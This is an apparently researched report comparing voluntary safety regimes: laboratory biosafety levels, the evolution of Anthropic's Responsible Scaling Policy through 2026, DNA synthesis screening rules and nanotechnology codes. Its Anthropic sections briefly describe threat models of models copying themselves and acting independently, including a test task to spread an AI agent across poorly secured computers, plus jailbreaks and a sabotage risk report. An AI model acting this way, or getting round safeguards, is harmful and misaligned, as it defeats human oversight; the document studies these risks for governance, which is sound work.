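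CDC and NIH wrote their biosafety manual as advice. AMSER, an online library for science teachers, catalogues the fifth edition as a voluntary code of practice with "advisory" recommendations. CDC's page on the sixth edition still calls the recommendations guidelines.

Other rules make this advice binding for some laboratories. The NIH Guidelines require similar containment for recombinant DNA work as a condition of funding, and local biosafety committees review the experiments. Federal law is stricter about select agents, which are pathogens and toxins officially listed as especially dangerous. Laboratories that hold them must register, inspectors can enter without notice, and violators face fines or prison. A private laboratory that studies a more ordinary pathogen without NIH money answers mainly to its own management and to general workplace-safety law.

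The manual by itself is therefore about as voluntary as Anthropic's policy, but grants and laws give many laboratories a strong reason to follow the manual.

### What infection records show

It is hard to tell from infection records how well the levels work. Staff can catch many germs outside the laboratory, so the source of an infection is often uncertain, as *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections* points out. Many cases also go unpublished. The American researchers Sulkin and Pike gathered 4,079 reports of laboratory infections in studies between 1935 and 1978, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, and in another study Pike put the published share at only 64 per cent. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes every earlier list of such events as incomplete, partly because case reports depend on people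 reporting their own accidents.

Canada's reporting system also counts exposures that made nobody ill. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* reports 322 exposure incidents involving 668 people. Nine people, or 1.3 per cent, became infected, and none infected anyone else. Most of the nine were highly educated or had many years of laboratory experience, so inexperience alone does not explain the infections. But these figures give only the chance of infection after an exposure. Judging the biosafety levels themselves would also require data on how many hours people worked at each level and how often accidents happened there.

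Infections occur even in well-equipped laboratories. A table in *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* lists dengue infections in level 2 laboratories in South Korea and Australia, and a graduate student in Singapore who caught SARS in a level 3 laboratory in 2003. Many of its entries give no level. Infections with the most dangerous organisms are extremely rare, but few people work with those organisms. The argument for the levels therefore relies less on infection statistics than on simple physical measures, such as making air flow into a room instead of out of it.

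### Anthropic's levels in 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic considered two sources of catastrophe: people misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon, and a model acting on its own in ways that nobody intended. It described four levels, each building on the safeguards of the one before:

| Level | Models | Protection against theft | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
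| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a system that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | Training to refuse harmful requests; rules for users; a way to report faults |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy itself and operate independently | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense | Experts try to obtain dangerous help and fail; automatic detection of misuse |
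| ASL-4 | Left undefined | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, in ASL-2. The protection against theft covered a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model and cheaply remove its safety training, so Anthropic judged a model's level by what the model could do without that training.

Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally capable model if training methods had not improved. It also tried to leave a safety margin by designing tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. For example, if the danger starts at 600 units, the test should trigger at 100. A model just under 100 at one test will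 be tested again before it reaches 400, so training should never reach 600 unnoticed.

This calculation depends on knowing roughly where the danger starts. After a year, Anthropic reported that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods, and that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide that margin.

To test for independent action, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a program that spreads an AI agent across poorly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This rule was cautious, because a model that succeeds on a tenth of its tries, each independent of the others, has a 65 per cent chance of passing a task (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably make such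 a model much more reliable with little extra work.

Anthropic's strongest promise was to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also committed to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic said in advance that it would not justify a risk by pointing to other companies taking the same one. When it estimated how much danger a model added, it would leave other developers' language models out of the comparison, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

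### What the template lacked

The table sets each element of version 1.0 beside its counterpart in biosafety.

| Element | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels, version 1.0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hazard | Summaries for known agents, then a risk assessment | Tests that Anthropic designs and runs | No list of known agents |
| Timing | Mostly before work begins | During training and at intervals afterwards | The hazard changes during development |
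| Levels | Four, all defined | Three defined, more expected | The highest levels are empty |
| Containment | Practices, equipment and buildings | Security for the weights | Fairly close match |
| Use by outsiders | None, because the organism stays inside | Filters and tests for a product on sale | No biosafety counterpart |
| If safeguards are not ready | The work does not start | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic enforces the rule on itself |
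| Oversight | Local committees, funders and, for select agents, federal inspectors | A company officer, the board and an advisory trust | No outside authority |

The missing list of agents matters because such a list makes a biosafety level quick to apply. A virologist who orders a sample of Marburg virus knows before it arrives which biosafety level it requires. Anthropic has to train a model at least partly before it can find out what the model can do, and better tools and prompting can make the same model more capable months later. Biologists face a similar problem when they alter an organism or find a new one, but most of their work does not begin that way.

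An equally important difference is that biosafety levels keep an organism inside a building, whereas an AI company earns its money by letting millions of people use its models. Half of Anthropic's safeguards therefore controlled a product already in customers' hands, which is more like regulating medicines than containing an organism.

Version 1.0 required a designated employee to report to the board every quarter. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic suggested outside audits only in its early guesses about ASL-4. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was still at ASL-2, no funder could withhold money and no inspector could close a data centre.

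### From levels to thresholds, 2024–25

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | "ASL" refers only to safeguards; separate thresholds for models' abilities |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No duty to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; no ladder of future levels |
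| 3.1–3.3 | April–May 2026 | Clearer thresholds; a larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A revised threshold for automated research; fewer staff guaranteed sight of unredacted risk reports |

Version 1.0 had used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, but in version 2.0 Anthropic used it only for safeguards. It set capability thresholds for models, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and specified which safeguards each threshold required. This was closer to the biosafety system, in which the levels describe laboratories and biologists grade the organisms separately.

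Version 2.0 also reflected some of the caution that the Asilomar scientists showed about unstudied DNA. Anthropic said it would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

In other ways the new version was looser. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a duty to make a reasoned case, dropped the sixfold margin and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of testing well. A review of the first year had also found small breaches. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged the risk from these breaches minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

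A more important change let Anthropic take its rivals' conduct into account. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, trace how the narrow emergency exception of 2023 became a general one. Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. This provision appeared only in a footnote, but it made the pause conditional on competitors more than a year before version 3.0.

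Version 2.1 ended the commitment to define each level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic had split its thresholds more finely and no longer thought that they fell naturally into levels. Levels work best if dangerous abilities arrive together, and there is little reason to expect a model that is good at biology to be equally good at AI research. But the decision left ASL-4 undefined. In the later policy of May 2025, Anthropic required ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and promised further details in a future update.

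The only change in Version 2.2 was that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had access to the weights or could request it. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It reasoned that ASL-3 was mainly about large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they were more likely to get around the model's filters than to obtain stolen weights. This may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect and had to meet it.

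### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of their helping a novice make a biological weapon was low. It had not established that any model could give such help.

In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic counted ASL-3 as a success. To meet the standard, its researchers had developed classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic found the cost to the company reasonable. Other companies adopted broadly similar policies within months after Anthropic published the first version of its own.

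Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original idea with the testing organisation METR and later led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that screening needed help from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product, someone had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and partners who sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. He says the policy set a public goal with the leadership's support, which made it hard for any of them to ignore the work. He believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) on these subjects.

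The effect on security was more mixed. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required them to stop skilled insiders. They worked hard to limit how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which slows down anyone trying to copy a very large file of weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from duller improvements across the company.

This testimony comes from people with a stake in the policy's reputation, and Karnofsky says he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved so much effort. It is still better evidence of a working mechanism than anything the 2017 Asilomar principles produced. The policy had a deadline, an official to press colleagues to meet it and, at least on paper, a serious consequence for missing it.

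### Where the ladder broke

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial ended.

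The threshold for automated AI research caused similar trouble. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Anthropic also thought that some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

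### What version 3.0 changed

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it would adopt regardless of what others did and those it recommended for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security against theft by states is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic has dropped its old commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It still promises to delay developing or releasing its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if its safeguards are weaker than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Williams and Freund say this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could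 lower if rivals did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead.

Anthropic also dropped the series of future levels. It wrote that fixed lists of controls for future abilities were "overly rigid", a judgement it has kept in version 3.4. It now prefers to state what a developer must argue, for example that thieves or users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and leaves open which controls would support the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

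Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a safety roadmap, whose contents it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only internally. Outsiders must review these reports in certain circumstances.

Later versions have mostly adjusted the details. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still choose to pause, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in both version 3.1 and version 3.4, and concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling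 the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky describes the rewrite as "learning from design flaws" and argues that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. A runner who aims for a personal record will probably run faster than one who aims for a world record. Resistance to jailbreaks was achievable, but protecting weights from the best-resourced states within two years was not, so staff preparing for ASL-4 had no sensible plan.

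Karnofsky also argues that the pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He expects the company's risk reports to be more honest without such a severe penalty.

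This is a serious objection to the old design, but removing the penalty is only one possible answer. A biologist whose experiment needs an expensive laboratory also has a reason to understate its risk. Biosafety rules deal with this by having a committee review the biologist's assessment, though its members are often colleagues. Anthropic could likewise have kept the pause and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental and suitable reviewers are scarce, so giving them that much power immediately would be risky.

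The argument about competition applies no matter who makes the decision. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. He also thinks governments would probably see Anthropic as alarmist and do nothing, because the evidence of danger would be ambiguous. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, but has "very low confidence" that anyone could specify the right conditions in advance.

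Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser policy is worse.

### The reviewers at GovAI

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic once it believed that a unilateral pause would be a mistake. It could pause anyway and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could admit the problem early and offer something else, which they thought was best. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

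They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release will cause much less alarm. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action will work. Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and grades its own progress.

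### A matter of trust

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old policy. But he argues that Anthropic still broke promises people had relied on, and that a good reason for breaking a promise does not cancel the consequences.

Considerable evidence suggests that Anthropic presented the policy as binding. In version 2.0, it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that many colleagues' statements in 2023 and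 2024 had made the commitments sound firmer than they proved, and called this poor judgement.

In Anthropic's defense, the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the exception for competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the exception applied only when another developer had crossed a threshold first, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little further risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross a threshold first.

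Mowshowitz and Karnofsky also draw opposite conclusions from the angry reaction. Karnofsky thinks it shows that people treated an early draft as sacred, which makes mistakes harder to fix. Mowshowitz thinks the anger was the only thing that ever enforced the policy. No regulator enforced it, so the only penalties for a breach were embarrassment and lost trust. If critics had accepted every revision calmly, the commitments would have had even less effect on what Anthropic did.

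Some critics thought the pause had been a mistake from the start. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the new reports but worried that without the thresholds as tripwires, danger might build up gradually, with no single moment when people would become alarmed.

### Poor fit, competition or learning

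The biosafety template's poor fit explains much of what happened to Anthropic's levels. Lists of controls suit hazards that people already understand, which is why CDC and NIH can write one for tuberculosis. Karnofsky defends keeping a list for ASL-3 on the same grounds, because Anthropic has built those protections and knows roughly what they should contain. It knows much less about what would make a far more capable model safe. In this respect, the template worked at the lower levels but failed for systems that did not yet exist, as Anthropic had warned in 2023 that it might.

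Anthropic says it gave up the pause because of competition. If it stopped while others continued, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The poor fit does not explain the decision, because Anthropic could have abandoned the list for ASL-4 and still promised to restrict its models if it could not meet the required safeguards. In version 2.0, it had already replaced fixed tests with a reasoned case while keeping that promise.

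Whether Anthropic also learned something depends on what evidence came before the change. The company had new evidence about the thresholds, including the inconclusive laboratory trial and two years of experience with testing. The evidence about the pause was older. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and in 2023 Anthropic had already guessed that ASL-4 security would take new research and several years of planning. But the company's leaders now saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so keeping the promise to pause might soon hurt the company.

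NIH had relaxed its containment rules because of evidence that the hazard was smaller than scientists had feared. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitment while its models were becoming more capable and it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk was low. Karnofsky did not think that the catastrophic risk from existing systems was high, but the pause was meant for later ones.

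A biologist who waited for a better-equipped building also did not fall far behind rivals, because most of them had to follow the same NIH rules. Anthropic could not impose its rules on OpenAI or Google. It now says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

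## DNA synthesis screening and the protein designers' pledge

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Since 2009 many of these companies have followed a voluntary code, under which they check whether an order contains DNA from a dangerous organism and whether the customer is who they claim to be. Companies that take these precautions have to compete with others that don't. The same problem led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause, but the DNA companies' code has lasted 17 years. In March 2024 scientists who use AI to design proteins promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that carry out such checks.

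### How the industry agreed on a code

In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace the concern to 2002, when scientists in New York State showed they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, was among the first to screen its orders, but many other suppliers did not. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from EBRC, an American research consortium. The reporter had taken scientists' advice to make the fragment as harmless as possible, but the story was a warning of how bad the publicity could be. Seven companies formed a group that summer to harmonise their practices, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

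In 2009 the industry nearly split over a weaker screening standard. A group of German suppliers had drafted a code under which human experts assessed suspicious matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, then proposed a fully automatic check against a prepared list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already had better screening, and the two companies withdrew the idea within months. That November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept the review by human experts. The five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, according to the trade magazine GEN.

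Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from a regulated virus. Under the protocol, the supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with public databases, and flags the match. An expert then decides whether to accept the order, look further into the researcher, or refuse. Because the virus is regulated, the supplier also verifies the researcher independently and asks what the DNA is for. The supplier keeps the records for eight years.

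The consortium and the US government have both since revised their documents, often in response to each other. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the latest protocol, which requires members to screen sequences as short as 50 base pairs (the units of DNA length), down from 200.

| Date | Document | Main content | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Consortium protocol | Checks on orders and customers | Members |
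| October 2010 | Government guidance | Similar checks on double-stranded DNA | Nobody |
| November 2017 | Protocol 2.0 | A shared pathogen database, updated every year | Members |
| May 2020 | Protocol 2.1 | Recommended checks on mixtures of short strands | Members |
| October 2023 | Revised government guidance | Adds RNA, shorter sequences, resellers and makers of benchtop machines | Nobody |
| September 2024 | Protocol 3.0 | Follows the new federal documents; 50 base pairs by 2026 | Members |
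| September 2024 | White House framework, final version | Buy only from suppliers that attest to screening | Federally funded researchers, from April 2025 |
| November 2026 | National policy | Buy only from suppliers that use a government-verified screening service | Federally funded researchers, in full from October 2027 |

### Why a voluntary code could work

Five companies could set a standard for the industry because they made most of its synthetic DNA. Screening is also easier for DNA than for AI models because a supplier has to manufacture the DNA and ship it to an address, which gives it a chance to check both the sequence and the customer. Once an AI model's weights are public, anyone can copy them without going through a supplier.

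Suppliers could also start from government lists. Governments already listed the pathogens and toxins they considered most dangerous, for laboratory security and export control, so companies did not have to decide alone which organisms to worry about. At first each member used its own database, but by 2017 they shared one. Anthropic had no such list when it wrote its AI Safety Levels. The suppliers' list has limits, because experts still disagree about which sequences from unregulated organisms are harmful. A 2010 study by the US National Academies found that nobody could yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

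Large buyers gave suppliers another reason to cooperate. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, which found that compliance with the voluntary 2010 guidance was pervasive. It also noted that researchers with federal money made up a very large share of American customers. A rule about where they could buy DNA would therefore influence nearly every supplier. The government did not adopt such a rule until 2024, so until then its purchasing power was mostly a potential threat.

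The law was a more immediate concern for suppliers. Some pathogen sequences are legally controlled, and a supplier that sends them to an unauthorised customer can be liable. A 2004 law on smallpox carried sentences of 25 years to life, and it defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. The companies that organised in 2006 wanted to reduce misuse and also to prevent more laws of that kind. The biologists at Asilomar had similar worries about outside control.

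### Cheaper rivals and unchecked members

Screening costs money, mainly because experts have to investigate the matches that software flags. As DNA has become cheaper, this cost has grown as a share of the price. If an expert's review costs $50, it adds 5 per cent to a $1,000 order but 50 per cent to a $100 one. A supplier that doesn't follow the code can skip the review, charge less and avoid questioning its customers.

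Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022 and still represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI. That share overstates the protection. The number of careless suppliers matters more, because someone with bad intentions needs only one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the funder Sentinel Bio, set a goal of having more than 80 per cent of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030.

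Membership of the consortium does not guarantee good screening either. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require another test afterwards. In 2024 three researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies they tested had been willing to supply DNA that the researchers thought should have raised concern. Twelve of the companies were members. The consortium called the study misleading, because the suppliers knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and said that its members had screened correctly. The industry had no independent inspector who could help settle such a dispute.

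### Is screening mandatory now?

According to *Safety by design*, no government required screening in 2023. By December 2026 the US government had made screening a condition of research funding, but no general US law required suppliers to screen.

In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity had already recommended that funded researchers buy only from compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator. The White House announced a funding condition in 2024, but suppliers only had to attest that they complied. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, as the early screener is now called, published such an attestation. Agencies were supposed to develop ways of testing these claims, but had not done so when President Trump revoked the order behind the framework in January 2025. That May,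 nine days after the condition was due to apply, he ordered agencies to revise or replace it. Epstein and colleagues found that some academic researchers no longer knew which rules to follow.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. A supplier must send every order of 50 or more units to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also confirm its customers' identities, tell federal authorities about flagged orders it cannot resolve, and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National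 Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

NIST will also run realistic tests on suppliers and screening services, which neither the consortium nor the 2024 framework had done. The penalties fall on buyers, who can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. NIH used a similar threat to enforce its recombinant DNA Guidelines.

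The policy therefore has the outside check and the penalty that the industry's code lacked, at least on paper, but it takes full effect only in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, cites Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST, the agency the policy depends on, will get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use.

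Private laboratories and companies that take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that also serves federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to those without federal money has little reason to pay for screening. The undercutting problem will therefore shrink but not disappear.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is easy to understand, since a law would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a law could also favour large firms over small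 ones, and suggest countering this with clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services. The bills were still pending when NTI wrote in mid-November, and NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress.

Some researchers doubt that a screening mandate is worthwhile. Epstein and colleagues describe one camp that regards such requirements as largely for show, because universities already oversee risky work. Others have argued that access to DNA is not enough, because making a pathogen also takes practical skills. Supporters answer that more people are acquiring those skills and that a single release could be catastrophic. The disagreement is hard to resolve with evidence, because nobody can count the attacks that screening has deterred.

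Other governments are also undecided. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require every supplier in the EU to screen, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected it to be adopted in 2027. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national rules on screening, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the consortium. American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, which gives foreign suppliers a reason to meet American standards.

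### The protein designers' pledge

AI models can now propose proteins that do not exist in nature. To make such a protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA that encodes it. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety that led to voluntary commitments, which scientists published in March 2024. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed at the launch, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* later put the number at over 170. The signatories include the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

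*Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* counts ten commitments in the pledge. Some are broad, such as avoiding research likely to cause harm. Others are more specific, such as evaluating the risks of AI models, reporting worrying research and buying DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's screening standards. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, the signatories reasoned that a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so DNA manufacturing is "a key biosecurity checkpoint".

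Nobody formally checks whether signatories keep these promises. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the organisers did not intend to enforce them and that a signature does not bind the signatory's university or company. In this respect the pledge is no stronger than the AI principles of 2017. But the promise about DNA is far more precise than those principles, and anyone who saw a laboratory's invoices could tell whether a signatory had kept it.

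The pledge also relies on a check that other people already carry out. Anthropic borrowed the layout of the biosafety levels but had to build its own safeguards and tests, while the protein designers sent their orders to companies that already had databases, experts and the power to refuse a sale. Even a signatory who ignored every other promise would face the supplier's checks on each order. These checks cover only the making of DNA. A supplier cannot tell whether a scientist evaluated an AI model's risks before releasing it, so the commitments about models depend on conscience and colleagues' opinion. AI companies' own safeguards on biological questions act earlier, before DNA is ordered.

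Since then, scientists have worked mainly on strengthening DNA synthesis screening. Developers updated some screening tools after AI-designed sequences exposed gaps in them. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) sets out recommendations from a January 2025 meeting that built on the pledge, including screening that can handle AI-designed sequences. Google DeepMind, whose researchers were not among the early signatories, has developed a trial watermark for AI-generated proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence about what they are making.

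From October 2027, American signatories with federal life sciences grants will have to buy from certified suppliers regardless of the pledge. The pledge will then matter most to scientists abroad and in private companies. Several senior staff at one such company, the American drug developer Generate:Biomedicines, have signed it, but only as individuals, according to the company's *Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

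## Codes of conduct for nanotechnology

DNA suppliers could write a code around one product, but nanotechnology is much broader. It covers particles in sunscreen, carbon tubes that strengthen plastics and, its early promoters hoped, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Between 1999 and 2008, researchers, companies and governments wrote several voluntary codes for it, and enough time has passed to see what became of them. Some of the people behind the first code also encouraged early work on AI safety.

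### Runaway machines and toxic particles

The American engineer Eric Drexler raised the first fear in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that could assemble almost anything from molecules. If such a machine could also copy itself outside the laboratory, the copies might multiply like bacteria and consume living things. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called on researchers to give up the technology.

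Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, defined the dangerous kind of machine as one that carries both the equipment and the instructions to copy itself. Nobody had built one, and Jacobstein argued that nobody needed to, because specialised machines that cannot reproduce could make the same products. But a skilled terrorist group might build one on purpose.

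The second fear was about nanomaterials that companies were already selling. People can inhale nanoparticles or absorb them through the skin, and some may pass from the blood into the brain. A material can also behave differently at this scale, and Jacobstein noted that most safety laws on particles did not account for this.

Governments mostly applied existing laws to nanotechnology. *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* (Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini, 2010) found that rules written specifically for nanotechnology were still rare. Officials and companies generally saw voluntary measures as a way to supplement existing law in the short or medium term. Researchers also wanted to avoid having controls imposed on them, as they had at Asilomar. Jacobstein urged them to adopt their own controls first, and expected the amount of later regulation to depend partly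 on how well those controls worked.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that Drexler chaired, held a workshop in February 1999 in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar. The 12 listed participants included Drexler, Jacobstein and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. They produced the first version of the Foresight Guidelines, which dealt mainly with self-replicating machines.

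Many of the precautions were features engineers could build into a design. One rule required a machine that carried its own blueprint to encrypt it, so that any copying error would turn the blueprint into gibberish. A faulty copy would fail to work, whereas a faulty bacterium sometimes survives and passes on its mutation. Jacobstein also writes that a machine could carry no blueprint and depend on encrypted instructions sent from outside, or could need a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature.

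Jacobstein's 2006 draft openly cites the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA as a template, under the heading "Successful Precedent". It presents them as an example of self-regulation by biotechnologists and points out that privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review when they had no duty to. Some companies did, but the draft leaves out that most laboratories complied because they could lose their grants. The Foresight Institute had no grants to withhold and no local committees to review designs.

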